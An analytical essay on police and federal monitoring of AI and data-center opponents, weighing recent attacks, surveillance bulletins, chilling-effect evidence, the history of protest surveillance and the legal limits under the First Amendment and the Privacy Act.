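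Imperial County, California, had two arrests within ten days, a disputed one at a meeting and another over alleged threats. At a county board meeting on April 7, a resident told the chair he had the signatures to recall her and added, "Count your days." Ismael Arvizu, 26, cheered. An officer made Arvizu leave and arrested him outside, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Man speaking against data center arrested at Imperial County board meeting* (2026). Arvizu said he was accused of trespassing, disturbing the peace, resisting arrest and threatening an official, and he denied making a threat. The board then voted 4–1 to approve a step toward the data center.

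On April 17, deputies in the same county arrested a 22-year-old man for allegedly threatening a data center developer in a Facebook group. KPBS's *El Centro resident arrested for allegedly making online threats* (2026) reported that the district attorney expected to charge him with making criminal threats, a felony, and with misdemeanor online harassment. The county did not publish his words, so outsiders can't judge how serious they were. But he was arrested over a threat of violence he allegedly made himself, while Arvizu's account describes an arrest for applauding someone else's remark about a recall.

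Arrests at meetings are therefore a poor measure of danger. Some may follow real threats or scuffles, but an analyst who counted them all as signs of extremism would include people arrested for clapping. The count would also rise whenever officials enforced their rules more strictly.

### How this compares with other political violence

Left-wing violence in the United States has risen over the past decade but remains far below historical levels of right-wing and jihadist violence, according to Homeland Security News Wire's *The Trump Administration's Global Campaign Against "Radical Left Terrorism"* (2026). The Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, reported in September 2025 that left-wing attackers had killed 13 people in the previous decade, while right-wing attackers had killed 112 and jihadists 82. But in the first half of 2025 it counted five left-wing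 attacks and plots and one from the right, the first time in more than 30 years that left-wing incidents outnumbered right-wing ones.

Critics of the White House can fairly cite the first finding, and the White House can fairly cite the second. Six incidents in half a year are too few to establish a lasting change, though left-wing violence had been rising since well before 2025.

The results also depend on definitions. The think tank counted violence, or the threat of it, that was meant to achieve political goals and have a broad psychological impact. It put environmentalism, animal rights, anarchism and opposition to capitalism on the left, and white supremacy, anger over abortion and opposition to government authority on the right. Neither list clearly covers the belief that AI will kill everyone. An analyst might put an attack over a data center's water use on the left because the motive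 sounds environmental, but an anti-government group raised the same complaint in the Washington case. The totals are so low that assigning the two April attacks to one side would noticeably change a year's results.

Earlier campaigns against technology and industry were much larger, and nothing comparable has happened to American data centers. Veilleux-Lepage cites a count of 239 significant arsons and bombings by the Earth Liberation Front, a radical environmental movement, between 1995 and 2010, or about 15 a year. In 2020, people who believed that 5G phone signals spread COVID-19 destroyed about 90 cell towers in Britain. Veilleux-Lepage also cites 163 direct attacks on the US electric grid in 2022.

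### Do the attackers fit the left-wing profile?

Authorities have identified no clear partisan motive for the Altman attack. According to The Soufan Center's *Violent Threats and Data Center Resistance Accelerate* (2026), Moreno-Gama's online history suggests that he moved from an interest in AI safety to fear of extinction and then to endorsing martyrdom. He had joined a group that wants to pause AI development and had posted regularly on its Discord server. The group distanced itself from the attack, as did many other organizations worried about AI.

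The Gibson shooter's politics are unknown. Pendley had boasted of being at the Capitol on January 6, 2021, and the group linked to the Washington plot was religious and anti-government. The Zizians are hard to place on the political spectrum. The Montreal vandals' slogan would suit an anarchist group, but nobody has identified them, and they acted in Canada.

The crime that best matches the "anti-capitalism" on Trump's list had nothing to do with AI. In April 2026, a warehouse worker in Ontario, California, allegedly burned down a distribution center while complaining on video about his pay. The fire caused an estimated $500 million in damage. He compared himself to the man accused of killing the health insurance executive Brian Thompson. The US attorney there described his motive as "hostility to capitalism and corporations."

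Researchers had warned that existing categories of extremism would fit anti-AI violence poorly. The Soufan Center's *As Data Centers Proliferate, Anti-AI Resistance Has the Potential to Turn Violent* (2025) described opposition to AI as "not ideologically uniform," arising from ethical, economic, environmental and religious concerns. Abrams traces hostility to technology through both environmental sabotage on the left and ecofascism on the far right, which influenced the gunman who attacked mosques in Christchurch in 2019. An agent using the views listed in NSPM-7 to look for the next attacker would have had little reason to notice Moreno-Gama, the only person charged in either April attack.

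### Will there be more?

Veilleux-Lepage makes the most developed case that violence will grow. AI can take people's jobs, raise their electricity bills, and influence decisions about their benefits or their liberty. He argues that it is often hard to tell who is to blame for these harms, because responsibility is spread among programmers, managers and officials. People who can't find the person responsible may instead attack a visible or nearby target, such as an executive or a data center. He expects this to become more likely when people also believe they have no legal way to object.

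He also predicts that as executives add security, attackers will turn to easier targets, including researchers, power substations and local officials. The Gibson shooting does not clearly confirm this, because it took place four days before the Altman attack and so can't have been a reaction to it. AI executives were already adding protection, however. Clara Broekaert, a Soufan Center analyst quoted in the Miami Herald, said that online threats increasingly name the officials who approve projects.

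Even if attackers remain few, they could do a lot of damage. In 2013, unknown gunmen shot 17 transformers at a California substation, causing more than $15 million in damage. Data centers use up to 26% of Virginia's electricity, so an attack on a substation there could do disproportionate harm. The Soufan Center expects the true scale of violent resistance to become clear as AI spreads through the economy and displaces more workers.

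But these are forecasts, and much of the evidence for them comes from online talk. Veilleux-Lepage writes that his framework does not predict how often violence will occur or when. Some of his examples, including the warehouse fire and the Thompson killing, were not about AI. The surge in online anger that began in April has not yet led to a matching rise in attacks on officials. Tom's Hardware and Scripps News surveyed the threats in August and September, and the only shooting at an official that either described was still the one at Gibson's home.

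The 5G attacks are a reason not to be reassured by the low numbers, since they grew quickly from false rumors. Complaints about AI have a firmer basis in fact and affect more people. It is reasonable to expect some further attacks, most likely by individuals, but there is no good way yet to say how many.

### How much police attention is justified?

The record justifies paying serious attention to a small number of people. Police should investigate the shooting and the firebombing as attempts to kill, follow up on threats against named people or places, and warn the targets. They also have good reason to help small towns protect officials and to work with utilities on guarding substations. If someone reports that a member of an online group has started praising martyrdom, as Moreno-Gama apparently did, officers should look into that person.

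The record gives much less support for watching opponents of AI and data centers as a whole. Moreno-Gama seems to have radicalized largely online, despite the New York analysts' forecast about mass protests, and nobody knows how the Gibson shooter radicalized. Based on the public evidence, watching for complaints about utility bills, which the Philadelphia analysts treated as a warning sign, would not have identified either man in advance.

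Heavy monitoring could also make violence more likely. Veilleux-Lepage, whose work supplies much of the security case, warns that treating opposition to AI as a security problem would probably speed up the escalation he fears. He told Scripps News that arresting someone for clapping was "a failure," because people who lose legitimate ways to be heard may turn to violence. He has no direct proof that this happens with data centers, but the advice is easy for police to follow. They can keep meetings open and send an officer after a threat without keeping files on the people who speak.

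## What are the civil-liberties objections, and how well do they hold?

The documents support two of the main objections. Analysts treated lawful speech as a sign of possible violence, and many of the signs they chose are too common to pick out an attacker. It is harder to show that the monitoring has kept AI critics from speaking, or that the government's stake in AI explains the monitoring. Opponents of the monitoring also point to a long record of police spying on protesters under presidents of both parties. That record is a good reason for strict limits, but it doesn't establish whether any one report was improper.

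### Lawful speech as a warning sign

Spencer Reynolds of the NAACP Legal Defense Fund and Paul Hetznecker, a Philadelphia civil rights lawyer, object that police intelligence units treat political opinion as an early stage of violence. Hetznecker told The Intercept that residents' worries about data centers were "legitimate, popular political concerns." He accused the Philadelphia analysts of recasting protected activity as "a breeding ground for something more sinister." A resident who complains about a data center ends up in the same report about extremists as a person who wants to burn it down, although only the second has given the police reason for concern.

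Sgt. Eric Gripp, the police spokesman, replied that such reports provide "situational awareness" and do not characterize protected speech as criminal conduct. He told The Philadelphia Inquirer that officers at the fusion center routinely search public information for threats to infrastructure, events and businesses. City police have also monitored social media for years to prevent looting, illegal car meetups and shootings. Gripp would not say whether they were still following talk about data centers.

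His reply doesn't address Hetznecker's complaint, which was that the analysts had linked protected speech to terrorism. They could do that without calling the speech a crime. They listed "more disruptive First Amendment activity" alongside vandalism as a sign that the threat was rising, though they evidently knew the activity was constitutionally protected.

Situational awareness justifies some police attention to protests. If 400 people plan to attend a hearing in a room that holds 100, the police need to know. But they can plan for the crowd using the public notice and a rough headcount, without an extremism bulletin that lists complaints about electricity bills.

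FIRE's *When police treat free speech as suspicious activity* (2026) describes a starker case from California. A bulletin, first published by 404 Media, covered a July 21, 2026 council meeting in Costa Mesa where critics of license plate cameras planned to speak. Analysts at the county's intelligence center had found no credible threat to the meeting, but they noted that public sentiment was mostly negative and still told police to look out for "unusual questions," "emotional confrontations" and "social media amplification." The speakers opposed cameras, not data centers, but any angry resident at a zoning hearing could match that description.

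The New York police report raises the same problem for people who fear AI itself. According to WIRED, its analysts warned that "paranoid views regarding AI" might spread after the trial of the Zizians. Those views were that a godlike AI is imminent and that people must devote themselves to making it comply with human morality or face "existential consequences." WIRED noted that milder versions of this fear are common among AI researchers and even AI companies. Police investigating several killings have good reason to study what the suspects believed. But warning that a belief may spread casts suspicion on everyone who comes to hold it, and nearly all of them will be peaceful.

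Some critics claim more than the evidence supports. In *Your Questions Answered*, an ACLU guide to data centers, John (2026) wrote that federal law enforcement "has encouraged crackdowns" on anti-tech extremism and singled out protesters for their viewpoints. She linked to the WIRED story, but none of the passages quoted from the documents shows a federal agency encouraging a crackdown.

The objection also has to allow for speech that police should read, and the clearest example from Philadelphia is the comments about the Amazon site near Berwick. Human Rights First's *Presidential Memo Purporting to Counter Domestic Terrorism and Political Violence* (2025), a statement against NSPM-7, accepts that political violence is a legitimate subject of government action but objects to lumping it with protest. That objection holds against the Philadelphia list of indicators and the Costa Mesa bulletin,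 but not against a report that passes on a threat.

### Can the indicators predict violence?

Reynolds also doubts that the information is reliable. In remarks to WIRED that The New American reprinted, he called suspicious activity reports "incredibly unreliable" and said they often describe vague or innocent behavior. He argued that the permissive standards for filing them let officers "see what they want to see in the facts." He had a similar complaint about private firms that try to extract threat intelligence from anonymous posts written in slang and in-jokes.

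Even perfectly accurate reports would run into a problem of arithmetic, because attackers are so rare. Suppose that 100 of the country's roughly 270 million adults will attack a data center or someone connected with AI. The chance that a randomly chosen adult is one of them is 1 in 2.7 million. Bayes' rule gives the chance for an adult who shows some particular sign:

chance given the sign = overall chance × (share of attackers who show the sign ÷ share of all adults who show it)

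The fraction in parentheses measures how much the sign raises the probability that a person is an attacker. If 70% of adults oppose a local data center, roughly as in Gallup's poll, and every attacker does too, the fraction is 1 ÷ 0.7, so an opponent is about 1.4 times as likely to be an attacker as a randomly chosen adult. That is the maximum for any sign that 70% of adults show, because the share of attackers who show it cannot exceed 100%.

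Rarer signs are much better predictors. Suppose that 0.1% of adults, but half of the attackers, post calls to burn data centers. The fraction is then 0.5 ÷ 0.001, or 500. The table adds an even rarer sign, based on what people do. All its figures are illustrative.

| Sign | Adults who show it | Attackers among them | Chance that one of these adults is an attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 270 million | 100 | 1 in 2.7 million |
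| Opposes a local data center | 189 million | 100 | 1 in 1.9 million |
| Posts a call to burn data centers | 270,000 | 50 | 1 in 5,400 |
| Has picked a target and bought materials | 200 | 20 | 1 in 10 |

A call to burn data centers is thus a far better sign of an attacker than opposition is, but an officer who treated everyone posting such calls as an attacker would still be wrong about 5,399 of every 5,400 people. Spending two hours checking each poster would take 540,000 hours, or about 270 officers working full time for a year, and would miss the 50 attackers who never posted anything. The assumption of 100 attackers is also generous, since news reports describe two such attacks in 2026. If there were two attackers and one had posted a call to burn data centers, only 1 in 270,000 posters would be an attacker.

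The last row shows why investigators prefer signs that involve conduct. Two hundred people are few enough to look at individually, and a one-in-ten chance easily justifies the effort. But such signs appear late, and many attackers never show them where others can see. Agencies that want to stop attacks early will always be tempted to use the more common signs, which predict attacks less well.

Police can reasonably reply that their indicators are meant to assess the risk to a place, not to identify a person. The Philadelphia analysts were writing about the region's data centers. A site manager can repair a fence without knowing who might cut it. A false alarm about a building leads to a few extra patrols, whereas a person wrongly flagged could lose her job or security clearance. The arithmetic is therefore a much weaker objection to general warnings for guards and utilities.

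It does not justify the particular indicators. Nobody could have checked whether complaints about utility bills become more common before attacks on data centers. The country has 4,313 data centers and roughly 1,000 more under construction, according to The New American, and the best-known shooting over one was at a councilman's home. An analyst can't learn from so few attacks whether angrier towns are more dangerous.

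Reports about places also tend to include information about people. The Philadelphia analysts described individual posts and a particular blog, and officers who follow the northern Virginia list would report whoever was holding the camera. Once a report identifies someone, the calculation in the table applies to that person again.

### Does monitoring keep people quiet?

FIRE argues that bulletins like the one in Costa Mesa create a chilling effect, in which people give up lawful speech because they fear official attention. Officials then know less about what their constituents think. Hetznecker voiced the same worry to The Intercept, saying he hoped police scrutiny would not chill the debate over data centers' effects on local communities.

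Many scholars doubt that anyone can demonstrate such an effect, because nobody can observe what people would have said if they had felt free to speak. The legal scholar Frederick Schauer, who wrote an influential early account of the theory, conceded in 1978 that its assumptions about behavior were "most likely unprovable."

Penney (2016), in *Chilling Effects*, avoided part of the problem by counting what people read. In June 2013, Edward Snowden's leaks revealed that the National Security Agency (NSA) was monitoring the internet on a vast scale. Penney chose 48 Wikipedia articles on terrorism-related subjects, such as Hamas, and compared their traffic before and after the news, using data from January 2012 to August 2014. If the theory was right, people would start avoiding articles that might make them look suspicious.

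Average monthly views of the 48 articles fell from 2,775,709 to 2,249,095, a drop of about 19% (Penney gives 19.5%). That comparison alone can't rule out a general decline in Wikipedia's traffic, so he also fitted a regression model to the monthly totals:

views = β₀ + β₁ × time + β₂ × intervention + β₃ × time since intervention + error

Here β₀ is the starting level, β₁ is the trend before the leaks, β₂ is the sudden change in June 2013, and β₃ is any change in the trend afterwards. In the first version of the model, Penney estimated a sudden fall of 995,085 views, about a third of the 2.96 million views in May 2013.

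The evidence for a lasting effect is less clear. In that first version, the trend did not change significantly, and views kept rising modestly from the new, lower level. Readers also rushed to the article on Hamas during the Gaza wars of November 2012 and July 2014, which distorted the data for those months. After accounting for this, Penney concluded that the long-term trend had also changed. Techdirt's article on the study, *The Chilling Effect Of Mass Surveillance Quantified*, notes that in earlier research on Google searches, the dip lasted only a few months.

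Penney had no true control group, since online surveillance can affect everyone, so he used other sets of articles for comparison, including the most popular ones on Wikipedia. He also asked 415 internet users to rate the 48 topics. When asked how likely they would be to avoid a topic if they knew the government was monitoring people online, they gave an average rating of 2.62 on a scale from 1 (very unlikely) to 5 (very likely). Penney took this as a sign of a chilling effect because it was higher than their other ratings, but it is below the middle of the scale, so the traffic figures are better evidence.

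It is unclear how far this applies to data center campaigns. A farmer who thinks a data center will dry up his well has a much stronger reason to speak than a reader has to open an encyclopedia article about terrorism, so he might go to the hearing whatever the police write down. But he also has more to fear, because he has to give his name in front of his neighbors and perhaps his employer.

Penney measured the effect of publicity about surveillance, which matters here because people can't be frightened by monitoring they have never heard of. Most AI critics could not have known about the police reports before WIRED described them in May 2026, so any large-scale chilling effect would have begun with the news coverage. A headline saying the FBI sees criticism of AI as terrorism could scare more people than the documents themselves would. Reporters were still right to publish, but accuracy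 matters more than usual in a story like this.

Nobody appears to have measured whether opponents of data centers have stopped speaking out, though the general signs suggest they have not. Annenberg found more opposition to local data centers in the summer of 2026, after the WIRED story, than in March. A photograph published with Boguslaw (2026), *AI Seeks Government-Sanctioned Spying on Dissenters*, shows activists in Times Square protesting Anthropic's stock market debut on November 19. But a movement can grow even as some people leave it, and those with the most to lose, such as immigrants and public employees, may leave first. Researchers could check for this by counting speakers at council meetings in the Philadelphia area before and after June 1, when The Intercept published the bulletin, and comparing the change with that in similar towns elsewhere.

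Violence also silences people. FIRE found that half of the students it surveyed shortly after Charlie Kirk's assassination felt less comfortable attending or hosting controversial events on campus. Emporia, Kansas, dropped public comment after officials received threats. FIRE concedes that free speech requires police to guard speakers and meetings. When police stop a man from shooting at a councilman, they also protect the debate over data centers.

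The chilling effect is plausible, and a careful study of a different activity supports it, but no one has yet proven that AI critics have fallen silent.

### The government's stake in AI

Critics also suspect that the agencies are protecting the AI industry. Gizmodo wrote that the threat of terrorism could give Trump's "AI-friendly administration a convenient reason" to monitor the anti-AI movement. Hetznecker told The Philadelphia Inquirer that watching people who challenge corporate interests was "a tired old police-state strategy."

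The worry is a conflict of interest. A judge who owned shares in a data center developer would have to step aside from a lawsuit over its building permit. Intelligence agencies have no such rule, even though the federal ones answer to a president who promotes the industry.

The usual reply is that governments also protect dams, pipelines and power plants that they have approved and often paid for. People don't see the guards at a dam as evidence of a plot against its opponents. AI industry groups are lobbying for the same status as dams and nuclear facilities, but Boguslaw's sources told him that the main effect would be more surveillance of individual critics.

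The reply is a convincing defense of guarding data centers, but a less convincing defense of watching the people who oppose them. Fusion centers have also written about opponents of oil pipelines, so the comparison shows that the practice is common but doesn't justify it. The government's stake is also weaker evidence than critics sometimes suggest, because it gives officials a motive but doesn't show that they acted on it.

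Comparing what fusion centers write about opponents of data centers and opponents of wind farms could help show whether the data center industry's standing in Washington influences their reports, but no one seems to have done this. Wind farms also draw angry crowds to county hearings, but Trump dislikes them. If fusion centers write about both groups in the same way, the industry's standing probably has little to do with it. If they leave the wind farm opponents alone, the suspicion that it matters becomes much stronger.

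The conflict is more direct in local government. John writes that developers regularly demand nondisclosure agreements from officials, who then can't tell residents what they are negotiating. Some of these officials later chair the hearings, set the rules for speaking and call on local police to enforce them. A council that has promised a developer confidentiality has a clear interest in limiting dissent at those hearings. Critics who blame the White House for the monitoring may be overlooking local officials, who have the most immediate reason to want it.

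### The record of protest surveillance

Defending Rights & Dissent's *Can the FBI Spy on the First Amendment?* (2026), a civil-liberties group's briefing for Congress, begins its historical case against domestic intelligence with the Palmer Raids, the roundups of left-wing immigrants after the First World War. The bureau's new intelligence unit, at first called the Radical Division, helped organize the raids. In 1924, after further scandals, Attorney General Harlan Fiske Stone tried to end the bureau's political spying, and the bureau disbanded the unit. The work resumed before the Second World War and continued until the early 1970s.

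Under Hoover, the FBI ran a program to "neutralize" Black leaders and civil rights groups called COINTELPRO, short for "counterintelligence program." The FBI also used it against the antiwar movement. The public learned of the program only after activists broke into an FBI office in Media, Pennsylvania, in 1971 and sent the files to newspapers. Reforms followed, including the Privacy Act of 1974, but there were new scandals. In the 1980s the FBI investigated opponents of US military aid to El Salvador as international terrorists. In the past decade it used the category "Black Identity Extremists," which many people took to cover supporters of Black Lives Matter.

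The FBI responds that it does not investigate protected speech or peaceful protest, and that it looks for violence, including by people who "hijack" legitimate protests. Defending Rights & Dissent acknowledges the rule against investigations based "solely" on speech, but argues that loose guidelines and a growing emphasis on preventing attacks still push agents toward investigating speech. This is a persuasive account of the pressure on agents. However, the group also writes in its briefing that the logic of NSPM-7 makes left-wing movements "innately responsible" for violence, which is the group's interpretation and not Trump's wording.

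Fusion centers have a shorter, mixed record. In 2012 the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations finished a two-year bipartisan inquiry into them. Its 146-page report found that the program had threatened civil liberties while doing little to combat terrorism, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Anti-terror data centers criticized* (2012). A press release from the office of Senator Tom Coburn, the Republican who had started the inquiry, says that federal work with the centers had produced no significant useful information for counterterrorism. Coburn added that they had "too often wasted money and stepped on Americans' civil liberties."

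Dansky (2012) recounted on the ACLU's website that the full Senate Homeland Security Committee soon denounced its own subcommittee's report and praised the centers for a "significant role in many recent terrorism cases." DHS officials have credited them with helping to uncover a 2009 plot to bomb the New York subway. If that is accurate, it is a real success. But the men in that plot were making explosives, so the case supports sharing leads about people who are preparing an attack, not writing up complaints about a construction project.

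Protest movements have attracted this attention under both parties. Besides the bulletins on Black Lives Matter and on pipeline opponents, and the private reports for which Pennsylvania's governor apologized in 2010, there are two further cases:

- **Washington, D.C.** SPLC's *D.C. Police Closely Watched Anti-Racist Groups for Years* (2021) drew on more than 26,000 leaked email threads from 2011 to 2017. They contained surveillance logs of demonstrations and records of undercover work against groups such as the local Black Lives Matter chapter. The Southern Poverty Law Center concluded that the police had meanwhile ignored a growing threat from the far right.
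- **Atlanta.** During the Biden administration, opponents of a police training center organized as Stop Cop City. According to Drilled, civil-liberties groups demanded that DHS stop treating "ideological support" for the movement as an indicator of violent extremism. Reynolds, then at the Brennan Center, said that DHS reports appeared to be motivating a politicized crackdown in Georgia.

Atlanta is the closest precedent for the treatment of AI critics. Local people opposed a large construction project, a few of them committed crimes, and analysts treated sympathy with the cause as a warning sign. This happened under a Democratic president who had issued nothing like NSPM-7.

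Some former officials compare the present surveillance to the worst abuses of the past. Mike German, a retired FBI agent, said the government's operation against immigration activists in Minnesota involved "exactly the kind of intelligence activities J. Edgar Hoover adopted." Common Dreams' *'Minnesota 15' Case Reveals Largest US Government Spying on Left Since COINTELPRO* quotes him and reports that more than 120 agents took part, at least 11 of them undercover. No operation on that scale against AI critics has come to light. In the reports described so far, analysts mostly read public posts and followed public meetings, which is much less intrusive than infiltrating or sabotaging a group.

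The record mainly shows that outsiders rarely find out about surveillance in time. COINTELPRO came to light through a burglary, and the Washington emails through a leak. That is a strong argument for rules that apply before analysts collect anything, because people who don't know they are in a file can't complain about it. Hoover's conduct is also a reason to check what the Philadelphia analysts did, but the record is weak evidence about a particular bulletin from 2025.

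### The conservative cases, and a rule for all of them

Conservatives have made nearly the same objections when the targets were closer to them. In October 2021 Merrick Garland, then attorney general, told the FBI to meet with local officials about threats against school board members and teachers. The National School Boards Association had just sent President Biden a letter comparing some of the incidents to domestic terrorism, and it later apologized for some of the letter's language. Republicans accused the administration of treating angry parents as terrorists. Garland's memo was about threats and violence, and he wrote that spirited debate was protected. But the FBI, with its counterterrorism division involved, then created a tag for tracking the threats, and parents could reasonably wonder what would get them tagged.

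The other case began in January 2023, when analysts in the FBI's Richmond, Virginia, office wrote in a memo that racist extremists were taking an interest in traditionalist Catholicism and suggested developing sources in traditionalist churches. They relied partly on a list of hate groups from the Southern Poverty Law Center. The FBI withdrew the memo within weeks, after a former agent made it public. The Justice Department's inspector general reported in 2024 that an internal FBI review had found poor analysis but no malicious intent.

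The Richmond analysts started with a dangerous criminal suspect who attended such a church and extended their suspicion to his fellow worshippers, much as the New York analysts extended theirs from the Zizians to other people who fear AI.

A single rule could cover both these cases and those of the AI critics by allowing police to record a person's lawful speech or associations only when specific facts connect that person to a crime or a credible threat. Sharing a belief with an offender would not be enough. Officers could still plan for crowds, and analysts could still warn a building's owners that it might be a target.

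The rule divides the documents fairly clearly. It would allow the Philadelphia analysts to pass on the comments about the Berwick site but not the complaints about utility bills. In northern Virginia, an officer could report an attempted break-in but not a photograph taken from the road. The rule would also exclude the "unusual questions" in Costa Mesa and the video about the Meta data center. Garland's memo would mostly pass, because it focused on threats and named no belief, though the FBI's tag would pass only if agents used it solely for actual threats. The plan for sources in Catholic churches would fail, as would any guidance under NSPM-7 that made anti-capitalism a reason to look into a group.

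The Minnesota case is an especially close parallel to the Catholic memo. According to FIRE's *This federal case against Minnesota protesters is worth watching* (2026), an undercover agent attended a meeting of immigration activists in a Lutheran church, recorded license plates and matched them to their owners. The resulting files included people's addresses and details about their families and jobs. A defense lawyer says none of those people did anything except speak. If that is true, federal agents monitored activists in a church in the way that analysts in Richmond had only proposed monitoring traditionalist Catholics.

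Few politicians have been consistent. Some Republicans who were outraged by Garland's school-board memo have said little about NSPM-7, and many Democrats who now object to NSPM-7 saw nothing wrong with the memo. Advocacy groups have been more consistent. In the Minnesota case, the libertarian Cato Institute, FIRE and the Society for the Rule of Law, a group of mostly conservative lawyers, joined a brief supporting a defendant's request for the government's surveillance records.

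The rule would make some threats harder to investigate. Daniel Moreno-Gama, who is charged with attacking Sam Altman's home, had apparently come to endorse martyrdom online before the attack. If he wrote that without naming a target, an officer following the rule strictly might not have been allowed to look into it. A version that allowed a brief look at anyone who praises killing would catch more such people, but it would also catch many angry people who plan no violence. Officers would need to delete what they had collected if they found nothing.

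## What does the law allow, and who can challenge the monitoring?

The First Amendment strongly protects AI critics from being punished for what they say, but it gives them much weaker protection against police reading and recording it. A prosecutor who charges someone over a post must show that it falls within one of a few narrow exceptions to free speech, while an analyst usually needs little more than a public safety purpose to copy the same post into a bulletin. Anyone who challenges the bulletin in court must convince a judge that it did definite harm, and most people who appear in such documents never find out.

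### Three posts and the criminal law

Two Supreme Court decisions apply to most of the violent talk in the police reports. In *Brandenburg v. Ohio* (1969), the Court reversed the conviction of a Ku Klux Klan leader whose speech at a rally hinted at revenge against the government. It held that a state can punish someone for advocating violence only if he means to produce imminent lawless action and is likely to succeed. Four years later, the Court overturned the conviction of an antiwar protester who had said the crowd would take the street "later," because a crime at some indefinite future time is not imminent.

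*Counterman v. Colorado* (2023) concerned a man who had sent a singer hundreds of unwanted Facebook messages. Colorado's courts had asked only how a reasonable person would understand the messages. The Supreme Court described true threats as serious statements that the speaker means to commit unlawful violence. It also required prosecutors to prove that the speaker was at least reckless, meaning he knew people might well take his words as a threat of violence and sent them anyway.

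Incitement is about getting other people to commit a crime, while a threat is about violence the speaker says he will commit. The two tests give different answers for three posts about a data center:

- **"Stop the data center."** The First Amendment fully protects this post. It calls for no crime and threatens nobody. If the author later blocks a bulldozer, the state can punish the trespass but not the slogan.
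- **"Burn down data centers."** This post calls for a serious crime, but the First Amendment almost certainly protects it too. It gives no time or place, and nobody reading it at home is likely to set a fire at once. It is not a true threat either, because the author doesn't say he will do anything. The answer could change if he shouted the same words to an angry crowd holding gasoline cans at the gate.
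- **A named target with a date.** Here the wording decides. "I will burn down the Berwick site on Friday" is probably a true threat, and federal law makes it a crime to threaten a building with fire or explosives over the internet. "Everyone, burn down the Berwick site on Friday" is harder to punish as incitement if the author posts it on Monday, since the Court has never said how many days count as imminent. Prosecutors would more likely charge him with soliciting arson. They would have to prove that he seriously wanted someone to do it, but not that the fire was imminent.

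A name and a date are not enough by themselves, since a meeting notice such as "Stop the Berwick data center, Tuesday at 7 p.m." contains both.

The meme and the anarchist blog post in the Philadelphia bulletin are closest to "Burn down data centers," so police could not lawfully have arrested anyone for the words alone. The man in Imperial County, California, who told a county official "Count your days" would also be hard to convict, because he had just said he had the signatures to recall her. But *Brandenburg* and *Counterman* restrict only punishment. Neither decision stops an officer from reading a post that no state could punish, and such a post can still be a good reason to check the locks at a substation.

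### What the FBI can do in an assessment

The Fourth Amendment generally requires police to get a warrant before they tap a phone or search a home. But reading public posts and attending public meetings are not usually searches under the amendment, so most limits on this kind of monitoring come from statutes, regulations and agencies' own manuals. Each of these covers only some agencies or some kinds of record.

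An FBI agent with an authorized purpose, such as preventing terrorism, can open an assessment without any facts that point to a crime. Under guidelines the attorney general issued in 2008, she can search public sources and commercial databases, interview people, follow someone in public and use informants. She can also use a grand jury subpoena to get a phone or internet subscriber's details. To open a preliminary investigation, which allows more intrusive methods, she needs information or an allegation that someone has committed or may commit a crime.

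The use of informants matters most for political groups. Chip Gibbons, who wrote the September 2026 briefing for Defending Rights & Dissent, says the FBI can have an informant infiltrate a group even at the assessment level, according to Common Dreams. An agent could not properly send an informant into a residents' association merely because it opposes a data center. But if the agent's stated purpose is to learn whether anyone there plans sabotage, the guidelines require no evidence of such a plan.

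The Justice Department has defended this approach since at least the Iraq War. In 2003 an FBI bulletin listed marches, banners and sit-ins as protest tactics and asked police to report any potentially illegal acts to the nearest JTTF. According to Common Dreams, the department's inspector general warned that such bulletins might violate the First Amendment. Jack Goldsmith, who headed the department's Office of Legal Counsel, dismissed the concern in an opinion that Gibbons reads as allowing the FBI to monitor protected speech as long as it says it is looking for possible crimes. The opinion guides officials and does not bind courts, but on that reading a federal analyst could use it to defend a list of warning signs much like Philadelphia's.

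Trump and Bondi could carry out NSPM-7 under the existing rules on assessments. Gibbons wrote that carrying it out "requires no new laws, no new agencies," because the FBI already had the power to monitor political speech. The directives changed what agents look for, and the old rules already gave agents wide discretion.

The 2026 counterterrorism strategy appears to depart from past practice. Democratic staff of the Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee wrote that the government generally does not map the membership of even the most extreme domestic groups unless it knows of plans for violence. If agents now routinely map groups without such knowledge, they will be using a power the FBI has long had but seldom used so broadly.

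### Federal records of protected speech

The Privacy Act of 1974 contains the most direct federal limit on political files. Under 5 U.S.C. 552a(e)(7), a federal agency may not keep a record of how a person exercises First Amendment rights unless a statute expressly authorizes the record, the person agrees to it, or the record is "pertinent to and within the scope of an authorized law enforcement activity." Agencies can exempt their criminal files from much of the Privacy Act, but not from this rule.

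Almost every dispute depends on whether the law enforcement exception applies. Suppose DHS kept a note that a named woman had complained about her water bill at a zoning hearing. The note would break the rule unless DHS could connect it to a real law enforcement activity. If the note were part of an inquiry into threats against the same site, DHS would have a plausible defense, even if the woman hadn't threatened anyone.

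Courts disagree about how long that defense lasts. In 2004 FBI agents wrote a memo about the website Antiwar.com and its editors, but the bureau did not open an investigation. In *Garris v. FBI* (2019), the federal appeals court for the western states ordered the FBI to delete the memo because keeping it no longer served any authorized law enforcement activity. The appeals court in Washington, D.C., had held in 1996 that an agency can keep a record that was pertinent when it collected it. An AI critic whom the FBI had checked and cleared would therefore have a better chance of getting the file deleted by suing in San Francisco than in Washington.

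The rule also has gaps that matter for AI critics:

- It covers federal agencies, so it does not bind the New York police or a state-run fusion center.
- It protects citizens and permanent residents, but not people on student or work visas.
- It applies to records about identifiable people. The DHS report on the image board thread, which the Philadelphia analysts used, may fall outside it if the users were anonymous.
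- A person who wants damages must prove that the agency acted willfully and, since a 2012 Supreme Court decision, that she lost money.

NSPM-7 could not amend the Privacy Act, but DHS's recent practice shows how much the exception can cover. In April 2026 Todd Lyons, then acting head of Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), answered a letter from Representative Maxwell Frost about whether the agency kept a database of protesters. According to the Senate committee's report, Lyons denied that ICE had a domestic terrorism database. But he confirmed that ICE collects information on people it suspects of threatening or impeding its officers, keeps the information even if it never arrests them, and can share it with state and local agencies that have a "need to know."

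Any federal file on a data center opponent would probably work the same way. An officer would describe a possible threat to a facility and include the opponent's opinions as background, without labeling the file a record of those opinions.

### Shared police files and the bulletins that escape the rule

Fusion centers work under a stricter federal rule, 28 CFR Part 23, but only for some of what they write. It covers criminal intelligence databases that police agencies share and that receive money under a 1968 crime-control law. As the rule stood when Trump signed NSPM-7, a center could enter a person in such a database only on reasonable suspicion of involvement in a definable crime. It could not record political views or associations unless they related directly to that crime, and it had to review entries and remove them within five years unless it could justify keeping them.

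The Philadelphia analysts could not have met this standard for a resident who complained about utility bills. They probably didn't have to, because the regulation governs files on suspected people and groups, and they were writing a general forecast about a type of building. The blog is a closer case because they named it. Its author could argue that the bulletin was an intelligence file in another format, but the city would answer that emailing an analysis to other police differs from entering a suspect in a database.

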